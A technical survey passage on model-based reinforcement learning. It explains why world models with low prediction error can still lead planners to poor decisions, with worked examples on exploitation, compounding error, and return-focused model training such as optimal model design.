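Learning to ignore distractors can be difficult, so they can hurt an agent that has to learn its own values even if they change nothing about the task. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) gave model-free agents 50 distractors as extra inputs, some designed to resemble the real inputs or to drift as the episode progressed. The average return dropped from 925 to 12 on a task in which a jointed arm has to reach a target, but only from 821 to 725 on a version of cart-pole in which the agent first has to swing the pole up. These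 agents had no learned model, so the experiment did not test the effect of prediction error.

Using decision-relevant error also requires knowing which inputs are relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from exploratory data by fitting a value function to a learned model and measuring how that function responded to each input. The estimates put about 40% of the weight on distractors, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. Knowing the relevant inputs approximately may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues counted the colour bit as a seventh relevant input in the first task, the correlation with success among the 48 noise models weakened from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out three of the relevant inputs had no effect, but only because the noise on all six had risen and fallen together. Leaving some out could matter for a trained network, which might be accurate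 on some relevant inputs and poor on others.

### Errors that change the order of plans

A model's effect on a search planner depends not only on which inputs it gets wrong but also on whether the errors change how the planner ranks its candidate plans. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) works out how much error a planner can tolerate on each plan. Suppose the best plan has a cost of 2 and we accept any plan with a cost of at most 3. The planner will choose an acceptable plan as long as the predicted cost of the best plan is off by less than 1 and the predicted cost of every unacceptable plan is off by less than the amount by which its true cost exceeds 3. The prediction for a plan with a true cost of 10 can therefore be off by almost 7.

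In an experiment on a simple navigation task with a hundred candidate plans, adding noise to the predictions for the ten best plans sharply reduced success, while adding it to those for the ten worst had little effect.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, found that a model may predict much better without ranking plans any better. They continued training LeWorldModel and a similar visual model, DINO-WM, and had each model choose from the same candidate plans before and after. In two cases, the additional training reduced prediction error by 23%. In one, pushing a T-shaped block, it closed half the gap between the original model's choices and those based on the plans' true outcomes. In the other, moving a cube, it changed 80% of the choices, but 13% were better, 16% were worse, and the rest were tied.

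An error that raises or lowers the predicted cost of all plans equally does not change which plan a planner selects. Lu and colleagues therefore measured only the error left after shifting and rescaling the predicted costs to fit the true costs as closely as possible. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, reductions in this remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in the chosen plans, compared with 0.61 for reductions in prediction error. Calculating the remaining error requires the true outcome of every candidate plan, which is practical in a simulator but rarely on a real robot. Reka's public benchmark *WorldModelGym* also evaluates models by the choices their predictions lead to. A model predicts the rewards of five action sequences, and its score depends on the actual outcome of the sequence with the highest predicted reward.

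Errors shared by all candidate plans can still be harmful. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li et al., 2026) splits the prediction error of four kinds of visual model on four tasks into a part common to all plans and a part specific to each. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 cases. In six of those, correcting only the plan-specific part improved the ranking of plans more than correcting the common part did, even though it left more total error. But in a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the common part led to better actions on two tasks.

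An error shared by all plans can matter when the planner scores plans by their distance from a goal. If the model predicts that every plan will end 10 centimetres too far to the right, the planner in effect aims 10 centimetres to the left of the goal. This can easily change its choice between plans that end within a few centimetres of the goal, but hardly matters when they end a metre away.

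## Errors that the planner seeks out

Most of the models in the gridworld study had random noise of the same strength in every state, but a trained network's errors are usually larger where it has little data. Like the error at the key pickup, these errors hardly affect the average error that training minimises. But a planner picks the action with the highest predicted return, however rare that action is in the data, so it is likely to choose an action whose return the model greatly overestimates. A larger network doesn't remove this problem, because even a network that could represent the true dynamics exactly can be wrong where it has no data.

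### Likelihood and reward across thousands of models

Lambert and colleagues introduced the name objective mismatch for the underlying conflict: training maximises the model's likelihood, while the agent's purpose is to earn reward. To measure the mismatch, they collected 1,000 cart-pole models and 2,400 HalfCheetah models from runs of PETS, a 2018 method that plans with probabilistic networks. They ran ten trials with each model and averaged the reward. They then calculated the log-likelihood each model gave to three datasets:

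- expert data, from runs with very high reward (2,400 transitions for cart-pole and 3,000 for HalfCheetah);
- on-policy data, which PETS itself had collected by the end of a successful run (3,780 and 90,900);
- whole-space data, from an even grid over all states and actions in cart-pole (16,807) and from random points in HalfCheetah (200,000).

The table gives the correlation between log-likelihood and reward, which would be 1 if reward rose in a straight line with likelihood.

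| Data used for the likelihood | Cart-pole | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.59, likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. In cart-pole, likelihood over the whole space did not predict reward. The training data covered little of that space, and the agent seldom needs most of it. Lambert and colleagues connect the 0.07 correlation for HalfCheetah to an unrecoverable failure in early trials, which split the models into two groups.

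These figures probably overstate the mismatch slightly. An average of ten trials is noisy, and cart-pole rewards have a ceiling of about 180, so models that solve the task earn about the same reward even if their likelihoods differ widely. When Lambert and colleagues calculated likelihood on batches of consecutive steps instead of shuffled transitions, the correlation rose slightly in cart-pole and improved in HalfCheetah. They suspect that a single outlier can dominate a shuffled batch.

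Likelihood can also be a poor guide for when to stop training. Lambert and colleagues trained 50 cart-pole models of each type on the grid data and tested the planner after every epoch, or pass through the data. With probabilistic networks, the reward peaked and then fell, while the error on held-out grid data was still slowly decreasing after 500 epochs. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error would therefore have meant choosing one from after the reward had fallen. However, the error on on-policy data started to rise before the reward fell, so it could have been used as a warning.

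### A model altered to fail

Lambert and colleagues also constructed a model with high likelihood and low reward. They started from a cart-pole model with a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They used CMA-ES, a gradient-free optimiser, to search for parameter values that lowered the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood on held-out on-policy data dropped. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the actions planned with the two models were similar except for a peak around step 25.

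This proves that high likelihood does not guarantee high reward, even when the likelihood is computed on data that the agent collected itself. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model with high likelihood and low reward, because CMA-ES was searching for one, and maximising likelihood doesn't favour models that lead to low reward. But a planner also searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, and it may find the ones about which its model is most misleading.

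### Model exploitation

Model exploitation is the tendency to choose actions whose predicted return is high because the model is wrong about them. Suppose an agent has a familiar plan with a true return of 100, which the model predicts almost exactly. It can also consider unfamiliar plans, each with a true return of 50. The model's predictions for these are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20. The planner will prefer an unfamiliar plan only if the model overrates it by more than 50, which has a 0.6% chance of happening for any one plan.

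| Unfamiliar plans considered | Chance of choosing one | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 99.7 |
| 10 | 6% | 97 |
| 100 | 46% | 77 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 50 |

The model is equally accurate in every row, and its error on data from the familiar plan is close to zero. The return falls only because the planner searches more thoroughly. With 1,000 unfamiliar plans, the highest prediction averages about 115.

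Background planning may have the same problem. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) found that MBPO's $Q$ estimates became very large on a simulated task in which a robot opens a drawer. They suggest that MBPO's policy was exploiting errors in the model.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation without reference to a particular planner. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be a policy's return in the model, as opposed to its true return $J(\pi)$. The model is exploitable if it reverses the order of at least one pair of policies:

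$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

They prove that a model is almost certain to reverse the true order of some pair of policies when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent can change its action probabilities gradually. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or when all policies have the same return in the model or in the environment. This follows because returns vary smoothly with the action probabilities. If some small change to a policy raises the true return and lowers the predicted one, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the two returns always rise and fall together, and the model ranks every policy correctly. The result still holds if the agent considers only near-optimal policies.

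The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every reversal, even a tiny one between two policies that no planner would choose. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also ask how large a reversal can be. They measure it by the smaller of the two gaps, which would be 15 for a familiar plan worth 100 and an unfamiliar one worth 50 that the model puts at 115. The two gaps add up to the model's value errors for the two policies:

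$$\big[J(\pi)-J(\pi')\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi)\big] = \big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')\big].$$

The smaller gap therefore can't exceed the largest possible value error, for which Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma gives the exact limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most a fraction $\delta$ of the probability in any state, no reversal is larger than $\varepsilon$ as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

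$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.005$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this safe horizon is about 15 steps, or $\gamma = 0.93$. A simpler, looser upper bound on the size of reversals is $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is $100\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $10{,}000\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Shortening the horizon can lead to a worse policy, because the best policy for the next 15 steps may not be the best for the next 100. An agent also can't determine $\delta$ from its data, since $\delta$, like $\varepsilon_p$, is a worst case over all states and actions.

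### Compounding error

Long horizons are also a problem because errors accumulate when the planner feeds predictions back into the model, as in the gridworld study. Researchers call this compounding error. Suppose a model overestimates the angle of the pole by 0.001 radians at every step, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by $L$. After $k$ steps, the error is

$$0.001\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

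| Growth factor $L$ | Error after 10 steps | After 33 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 0.222 | 1.164 |

In a system that settles down by itself, the error levels off at 0.01. In an unstable system such as a falling pole, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor above 1. If that factor is 1.1, the error takes 33 steps, or two-thirds of a second, to exceed 12 degrees (0.21 radians), the angle at which the episode ends.

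Because errors can grow at different rates, a model with a lower one-step error may be a worse predictor over many steps. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) found a large reversal of this kind with data from a balancing unicycle robot. They trained the same network with different losses. Some scored each prediction made from a recorded state. Others scored all the predictions in a 40-step sequence, where the network started from a recorded state and then used its own predictions as input. They also compared the usual likelihood with CRPS, a score whose penalty for a large error grows in proportion to the error instead of its square.

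| Training | Median one-step squared error | Median error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states, single steps, likelihood | 0.005 | 0.371 |
| Recorded states, CRPS | 0.005 | 0.200 |
| Own predictions, likelihood | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Own predictions, CRPS | 0.010 | 0.021 |

The network in the last row had twice the one-step error of the network in the first row, but its error after 100 steps was about eighteen times smaller. Most of the improvement came from training on the network's own predictions. That training is less reliable with a likelihood loss, which produced infinite or undefined gradients on every chaotic system among the 18 systems Brunzema and colleagues simulated.

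They did not test whether better long-range predictions improved control. All of their losses still measure prediction error along recorded trajectories, so they do not guard against model errors when a planner leaves those trajectories.

### Collecting data where the plan leads

One remedy for exploitation is to execute the plan and add the results to the training data. In the earlier example, the agent would execute the overrated plan, earn 50 instead of the predicted 115, and correct its model. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) analyzed how well this works when the model class is misspecified.

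They first analysed an agent that fits its model once. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's error in next-state probabilities, measured like $\varepsilon_p$ but averaged over the data. Let $c_\pi$ be the largest ratio between how often policy $\pi$ visits a state–action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. If the planner solves the model exactly, its policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of any other policy $\pi'$ by at most

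$$\frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2} \cdot \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{range}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{range}}$ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards. If the new policy spends a tenth of its time in a situation that makes up a thousandth of the data, $c_{\hat\pi}$ is at least 100. Nobody can know this ratio before planning, and exploitation tends to make it large, because it draws the planner to places with little data.

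Ross and Bagnell's method removes $c_{\hat\pi}$ from the bound by repeating the usual loop of planning, collecting data and refitting the model to all the data so far. In each round, half of the new transitions come from running the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations.

After enough rounds, the best policy found falls short of $\pi'$ by at most

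$$c_{\pi'} \cdot \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{range}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_{\text{class}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the lowest average error that any model in the class achieves on the accumulated data. For a maximum-likelihood fit, the square root of twice the lowest KL divergence takes its place. The ratio $c_{\pi'}$ now compares $\pi'$ only with the exploration data, so these should cover what a good policy would do. Keeping them at half of the total matters because a misspecified model can't fit everything. If they were only a small share, training could sacrifice them for a better fit to the agent's current behaviour, and the agent might settle for a mediocre policy.

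If $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is large, the guarantee is of no use and the engineer needs a better model class. This happens in the earlier example with two coordinates and one hidden unit, where every model has a large error. For the guarantee to be useful, the error may need to be very small. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward range of 1 and $c_{\pi'} = 2$, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires an $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ of about 0.00005.

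In simulation, the method worked much better than one would expect from these numbers. Ross and Bagnell tested it on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, using linear models. In one hovering task, the controls took effect one step late, a delay that no model in the class could represent. Their method learned to hover with each of three sources of exploration data, while fitting the model to exploration data alone worked with only one. Their method also outperformed the expert, a controller designed from a linear approximation of the true dynamics near the hovering position. Noise and the delay pushed the helicopter away from that position, and their method fitted its model to the states the helicopter actually reached.

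### Rewards for impossible states

A flawed model may predict states that never occur in the environment, and an agent can't learn from real data what reward such a state should have. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with Shooter, a simple video game. The reward is -1 for firing a bullet, 10 for hitting a target and 20 for hitting its centre. The model predicts each pixel from a small surrounding patch of the previous image. If the patch is too small to include both the target and the bullet beneath it, the model can't predict the explosion correctly. A reward function that detects real explosions then gives no reward for a hit in the predicted images, although it is correct for every image that the game can produce.

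Talvitie's solution is to train the reward model on the flawed predictions. The agent carries out a sequence of actions in the game, and the model simulates the same actions from the same starting image. The reward model then learns to predict the real reward from the simulated image. If a distorted explosion appears in the simulation when the agent really hits the centre, the reward model learns to predict 20 points for it. As in the gambling example, an adjusted reward compensates for a wrong transition.

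Talvitie proves a bound for deterministic environments and for action sequences chosen without regard to the state, such as random ones. If $s_t$ is the real state at step $t$ and $z_t$ is the model's, the average error in predicted return over $T$ steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|.$$

The bound contains no separate term for errors in the predicted states. They matter only if they lead to wrong rewards.

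In the version of Shooter with patches that were too small, planning failed with the correct reward function. With a reward model trained on the flawed images, planning did about as well as with a perfect model, as long as the dynamics model had also learned from its own predictions. When it hadn't, small errors spread through the image. In another version, where the model's only limitation was that it couldn't follow the moving centres of the targets, these errors compounded until the predicted images were useless.

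A reward model trained in this way suits only one dynamics model. A less accurate dynamics model might allow better reward predictions, but this method would not find it because it fits the dynamics without regard to reward.

### Weighting data near good trajectories

Lambert and colleagues proposed fitting the model most closely in the states a good policy would visit. They weighted each transition's loss in proportion to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the transition's distance from the nearest point on an expert trajectory. In cart-pole, this raised the reward with little training data, but results became more variable with larger datasets.

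The weighting can be too narrow. When Lambert and colleagues trained only on transitions very close to the expert trajectory, the reward fell, because the planner inevitably strayed into states where the model was unreliable. The method also requires a good trajectory in advance, which an agent that hasn't yet learned the task doesn't have. Weighting each transition by its reward would avoid this requirement, but Lambert and colleagues expect that it would concentrate the model's accuracy around the goal and neglect the states leading to it.

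### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the model and the policy to maximise the same quantity, a lower bound on the logarithm of the true return. The idea is easiest to see for a single action with a positive reward $r$ that depends on the outcome. Let $p$ be the true probability of an outcome and $q$ the model's. Since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

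$$\log \mathbb{E}_p[r] = \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p}{q}\, r\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log r + \log\frac{p}{q}\right].$$

The term $\log(p/q)$ penalizes outcomes that the model predicts more often than they occur. Suppose an action earns 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, so its true average is 1.9. The last column below converts the bound back from logarithms.

| Model's probability of earning 10 | Predicted average reward | Lower bound |
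|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.9 | 1.26 |
| 0.53 | 5.7 | 1.90 |
| 0.90 | 9.1 | 1.37 |

A planner using the model in the last row would predict 9.1, but the bound never exceeds the true 1.9. The accurate model, in the first row, does not give the highest bound. The model that does is optimistic, because it raises the probability of each outcome in proportion to its reward.

For whole trajectories, Eysenbach and colleagues have the policy maximise the discounted sum of an altered reward,

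$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r + \log\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{q(s' \mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma),$$

over transitions that the model predicts. The true probability $p$ is unknown, so they train a classifier to tell real transitions from predicted ones and estimate the ratio from its output. The bound holds only if the classifier is perfect.

An experiment in a gridworld with obstacles used a model deliberately limited to predicting the same movements for every square in a 3-by-3 block, so it couldn't represent obstacles smaller than a block. Without the classifier's penalty, the agent tried to walk through a wall. With the penalty, the altered reward was low near the obstacles, where the model was inaccurate, and the agent reached the goal.

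On simulated robots, the penalty hurt performance because it discouraged the agent from exploring unfamiliar situations. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained the policy on the ordinary reward and kept only the new way of training the model, although this meant losing the guarantee. This version did about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. They think it did better on those four because its model was probably more accurate on the complicated contacts between the robot and the objects it handled.

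## Training a small model for return instead of accuracy

Eysenbach and colleagues maximise a bound that penalises predictions that differ from what really happens. In 2021, Nikishin and colleagues introduced optimal model design (OMD), which has no such penalty and trains the model only for the return of the agent that plans with it. OMD has the same aim as Joseph and colleagues' search but uses gradients, so it also works for neural networks.

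### From the model to the return

A model's parameters $\theta$ affect the return through a chain. The predicted rewards and transitions determine a Q-function, namely the one that Bellman updates with the model leave unchanged. The Q-function determines a policy, and the policy earns a return $J$ in the real environment. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{dJ}{d\pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dQ}\cdot\frac{dQ}{d\theta}.$$

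This only works if every link is smooth, and picking the action with the highest $Q$ is not. A small change in $Q$ usually leaves the choice as it was and occasionally reverses it. OMD therefore uses softened versions of the policy and the value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}, \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Lowering the temperature $\alpha$ makes the policy choose the action with the highest $Q$ value more often and brings $V(s)$ closer to that value. If two actions have $Q$ values of 5 and 4, the policy picks the better one 73% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$. $V(s)$ is 5.31 at $\alpha = 1$ and almost exactly 5 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

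The first factor in the chain is the policy gradient, which model-free methods estimate from real episodes by checking which actions preceded above-average returns. The second follows from the formula for $\pi$. The third is the hardest to compute because the planner finds $Q$ by repeating Bellman updates until the values stop changing, and differentiating through every update would take a lot of memory.

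The implicit function theorem avoids this, since it needs only the final $Q$. Let $B_\theta$ be the softened Bellman update computed with the model, and let $F(\theta, Q) = Q - B_\theta Q$. The planner's solution satisfies $F = 0$. If $\theta$ changes slightly, $Q$ has to change in such a way that $F$ stays at zero, so

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial Q}\cdot\frac{dQ}{d\theta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dQ}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial Q}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}.$$

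When a table stores the $Q$ values, $\partial F/\partial Q$ is $I - \gamma \hat P^\pi$, where $\hat P^\pi$ contains the model's probabilities of moving between state–action pairs. This matrix is always invertible because $\gamma$ is below 1. As in Jamieson's identity, the inverse adds up the effects of a changed prediction along the trajectories that the model predicts.

The simplest example has one state and one action, and the model predicts a reward of $\hat r$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $Q = \hat r + 0.9Q$, which can be written as $F = 0.1Q - \hat r = 0$. Then $\partial F/\partial Q = 0.1$ and $\partial F/\partial \hat r = -1$, so $dQ/d\hat r = 10$ by the implicit function theorem. Solving the equation directly gives $Q = 10\hat r$, which has the same derivative.

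### A test with two states

Nikishin and colleagues first tried the method on an environment with two states and two actions, where they could calculate everything exactly, so a lack of data could not affect either agent. The discount factor was 0.9, and each agent was equally likely to start in either state.

| State and action | Reward | Chance that the next state is B | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
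| A, action 1 | −0.45 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| A, action 2 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| B, action 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.89 |
| B, action 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

Action 1 is best in both states. In A it costs more at first, but it is the only practical way to reach B.

The model had twelve parameters, four for the rewards and eight for the transition probabilities. Nikishin and colleagues controlled the misspecification by limiting the norm of the parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares). With a limit of zero, the model can only predict rewards of zero and equal chances of reaching A and B. OMD followed the gradient of the return within the limit, while the comparison agent minimised the KL divergence of its transitions and the squared error of its rewards. When the limit excluded the true model, OMD achieved a higher return.

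The numbers in the table give the true model a norm of about 4.8, mostly because probabilities as extreme as 0.99 need large parameters. A model that leads to the right actions can have a far smaller norm. For example, a model that predicts equal chances everywhere, a reward of 0.05 for action 1 and a reward of −0.05 for action 2 has a norm of 0.1. At the temperature of 0.01 that Nikishin and colleagues used, an agent with this model chooses action 1 practically every time.

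Under a tight limit, the most accurate model is roughly a shrunken copy of the truth. It still predicts a lower reward for action 1 in A. Action 1 makes up for this by an amount equal to the difference in the chance of reaching B multiplied by the difference in value between B and A. Both differences shrink, so their product shrinks faster than the difference in reward, and the planner wrongly picks action 2. Even if the agent still chooses correctly in B, this one mistake lowers its return from 1.03 to 0.22.

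### The bound on the error in Q

Nikishin and colleagues also bound how far the Q-function of an OMD model, $\hat Q$, can be from $Q^*$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real and the model's Bellman update of $\hat Q$. Both functions are unchanged by their own updates, so

$$Q^* - \hat Q = (BQ^* - B\hat Q) + (B\hat Q - B_\theta \hat Q).$$

The first bracket is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between $Q^*$ and $\hat Q$, and the second is at most $\varepsilon$. Solving for the largest gap gives

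$$\max_{s,a}\big|Q^*(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)\big| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the same model, this bound gives no better guarantee than the simulation lemma, even though the lemma divides the transition error by $(1-\gamma)^2$, because the two errors are in different units. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a transition error of 0.01 can cause an error of up to 0.495 in a Bellman update. Dividing that by $1-\gamma = 0.01$ gives 49.5, the same number as the simulation lemma. The new bound is appealing because OMD targets the Bellman error directly, while a likelihood fit reduces it only indirectly.

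Both bounds are only upper limits, so comparing them doesn't tell us which agent earns more. An error in $Q$ also doesn't necessarily reduce the return. For example, the small model with a norm of 0.1 estimates the value of action 1 in B as 0.5 instead of 1.89, but its policy is still practically optimal. Nikishin and colleagues compared the actual errors in the two-state environment and found that OMD's Q-function was closer to $Q^*$ when capacity was limited.

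The later paper *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a predictive model to yield an optimal policy. *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (2024) derives such conditions for search planners. Its conditions concern only the model's one-step predictions, and they involve the true $V^*$, so they differ from any criterion of fit to data. A model that predicts the expected next state can give locally optimal control in certain restricted classes of problem, but outside those classes even local optimality is not guaranteed.

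### The version for neural networks

A neural network can't satisfy the model's Bellman equation exactly in every state, so the practical version of OMD only asks that training on the model's predictions has converged. Let $w$ be the weights of the Q-network, $\bar w$ a copy that follows them slowly to keep training stable, and

$$L(\theta,w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_w(s,a) - B_\theta Q_{\bar w}(s,a))^2\big]$$

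the inner loss, whose targets come from the model. The condition $\partial L/\partial w = 0$ replaces $F = 0$. The outer loss, $L_{\text{true}}(w)$, has the same form but takes its rewards and next states from real transitions. Nikishin and colleagues found that using the return itself as the outer objective required more samples, so the practical method does not optimise return directly.

The agent repeats the following loop:

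1. Act in the environment with the softened policy and store the transition.
2. Draw stored state–action pairs, predict their rewards and next states with the model, and take one gradient step on $w$ to reduce the inner loss.
3. Change $\theta$ to reduce the outer loss.

The maximum-likelihood agent follows the same loop, except that in the third step it fits the model to the observed transitions.

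For the third step, the implicit function theorem calls for the inverse of $\partial^2 L/\partial w^2$, a matrix with a row and a column for every weight of the Q-network. Nikishin and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves

$$\frac{dL_{\text{true}}}{d\theta} \approx -\frac{\partial L_{\text{true}}}{\partial w}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial w}.$$

This is a crude approximation. In the example with one state, fixing the copy $\bar w$ already reduces $dQ/d\hat r$ from 10 to 1, because it leaves out the effect of a higher value on later targets. Replacing the inverse matrix with the identity then changes only the scale of the gradient. In a network, where one weight influences many values, it can also change the gradient's direction. Nevertheless, Nikishin and colleagues found, to their surprise, that using the inverse matrix gave no benefit.

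In the formula, $\partial L_{\text{true}}/\partial w$ is the Q-network's gradient on real transitions, and $\partial L/\partial w$ is its gradient on the model's predictions. Updating the model with the formula increases the inner product of the two gradients, so the model learns to make predictions that move the Q-network in the direction real data would.

Suppose $Q(s,a)$ is 5, the target from real data is 8 and the target from the model is 3. Training then raises the model's target and keeps raising it while $Q$ is below 8, even if the model's target has passed 8. If $Q$ rises above 8, training lowers the model's target. The process stops only when all three numbers agree, and it never compares the predicted next state with the real one.

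### Cart-pole with few hidden units

In the main experiments, Nikishin and colleagues trained agents on cart-pole for 200,000 steps, with ten random seeds per setting. They compared OMD with the maximum-likelihood agent and with a baseline based on the value-equivalence principle of Grimm and colleagues. In one series they gave the model 1 to 12 hidden units, and in another they added 16 to 512 distractors to the state.

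When the model had few hidden units, OMD achieved a higher return than both methods it was compared with. Its model was useful even with a single hidden unit, and one such run reached the maximum return of 500. That run's model made almost no use of the cart's velocity and predicted positions that the cart could never occupy.

One unit can be enough because the agent chooses actions using the Q-network, which receives the full state, and the model only supplies the network's targets. The agent can learn a good deal about which way to push from a single number that combines the pole's angle with how fast it is falling.

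The squared errors of the models' predictions are striking.

| Hidden units | Maximum likelihood | OMD | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 11.6 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.00001 | 5.7 | 1.5 |

At every size, the OMD model predicted worse than a network with random weights. A squared error of 8.5 in a single quantity would mean the prediction was off by about 2.9, which is more than the distance from the centre of the track to its end.

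Lack of capacity can't explain these errors. A network with six hidden units can predict cart-pole almost perfectly when trained by maximum likelihood, yet the OMD model of that size has an error of 11.6. The OMD loss doesn't reward accuracy, so the model's predictions can take any values that give the Q-network useful targets. The small model isn't giving up accuracy on unimportant quantities to gain it on important ones.

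The last rows also show when OMD has little to offer. A maximum-likelihood model with an error of 0.00001 is a practically correct model of cart-pole, so changing the training objective can improve the planner's decisions very little.

### Cart-pole with distractors

OMD also kept more of its return than the maximum-likelihood agent as the number of distractors grew. The reason is less obvious than in the earlier example with two coordinates, where the distractor was predictable and the model had only one hidden unit for both the distractor and the relevant coordinate. Here the distractors are samples from a standard Gaussian. If each is drawn afresh at every step, the state doesn't help predict it, so the least-squares prediction is zero, which requires no hidden units.

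With finite data, however, the noise can overwhelm training. Each unpredictable distractor contributes a squared error of about 1, so 512 of them contribute about 512. The pole's angle stays within 0.21 radians of upright during an episode, so even predicting one extreme when the other occurs adds only 0.18 to the squared error. The gradients therefore consist mostly of noise, and a network can easily fit chance patterns in it.

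The value-equivalence baseline failed with any number of distractors. Its model has to reproduce the real Bellman updates for a set of policies that ignore the state and for five value functions. These value functions are networks with random weights, as in the original cart-pole test of value equivalence. If such a network gave 4 real inputs and 16 distractors equal influence, the distractors would cause 80% of the variation in its output. With 512 distractors, they would cause 99%. The true shares are probably higher, since the distractors vary more than the angle does. The baseline therefore trains its model mainly to predict noise that has passed through a random function.

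This weakness comes more from the chosen value functions than from value equivalence itself. Functions that depended only on the pole and the cart would avoid it, but choosing them requires knowing which inputs matter. OMD gets that information from the reward, through the Q-network.

### HalfCheetah and the ablations

On HalfCheetah, Nikishin and colleagues varied either the number of hidden units in the model, from 2 to 64, or the number of distractors, from 8 to 256, with five runs per setting. They trained the policy on the model's predictions using soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm. OMD again did better than the maximum-likelihood agent when the model was small, and distractors reduced its return less. The maximum-likelihood agent was a simplified MBPO that used one network instead of several and didn't learn variances. The omitted features help MBPO cope with model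 error, so the result doesn't show that OMD would beat the full method. They didn't test a value-equivalence baseline on this task.

The cart-pole ablations show that OMD also depends on double Q-learning, an ordinary safeguard from model-free learning that uses two Q-networks so that an error in one doesn't feed directly into its own targets. Nikishin and colleagues found that the agent overestimated its values without this safeguard. Suppose two actions are both worth 10 and a single network estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The higher estimate then averages 10.56. If this bias recurs at every update, it can grow to about 56 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The outer loss does little to prevent this, because its targets combine real rewards and next states with the Q-network's own estimates.

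### Dynamics or stored values

It is unclear what a model has learned when it predicts worse than an untrained network but still leads to a perfect score. In the second step of the loop, the agent draws state–action pairs from its stored data, which also includes the real outcome of each pair. A model-free agent could make the same update using those outcomes. In the cart-pole experiments, the model therefore gives the agent no information about actions it hasn't tried, although providing that information is normally a main reason for having a model.

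The comparison with maximum likelihood is still fair, because both agents use their models in the same way and differ only in the training objective. But it can't show that either model is better than no model. For that, we would need a model-free agent with the same Q-network, stored data and double Q-learning. The cart-pole code that Nikishin and colleagues released has agents for OMD, maximum likelihood and value equivalence, but no model-free agent.

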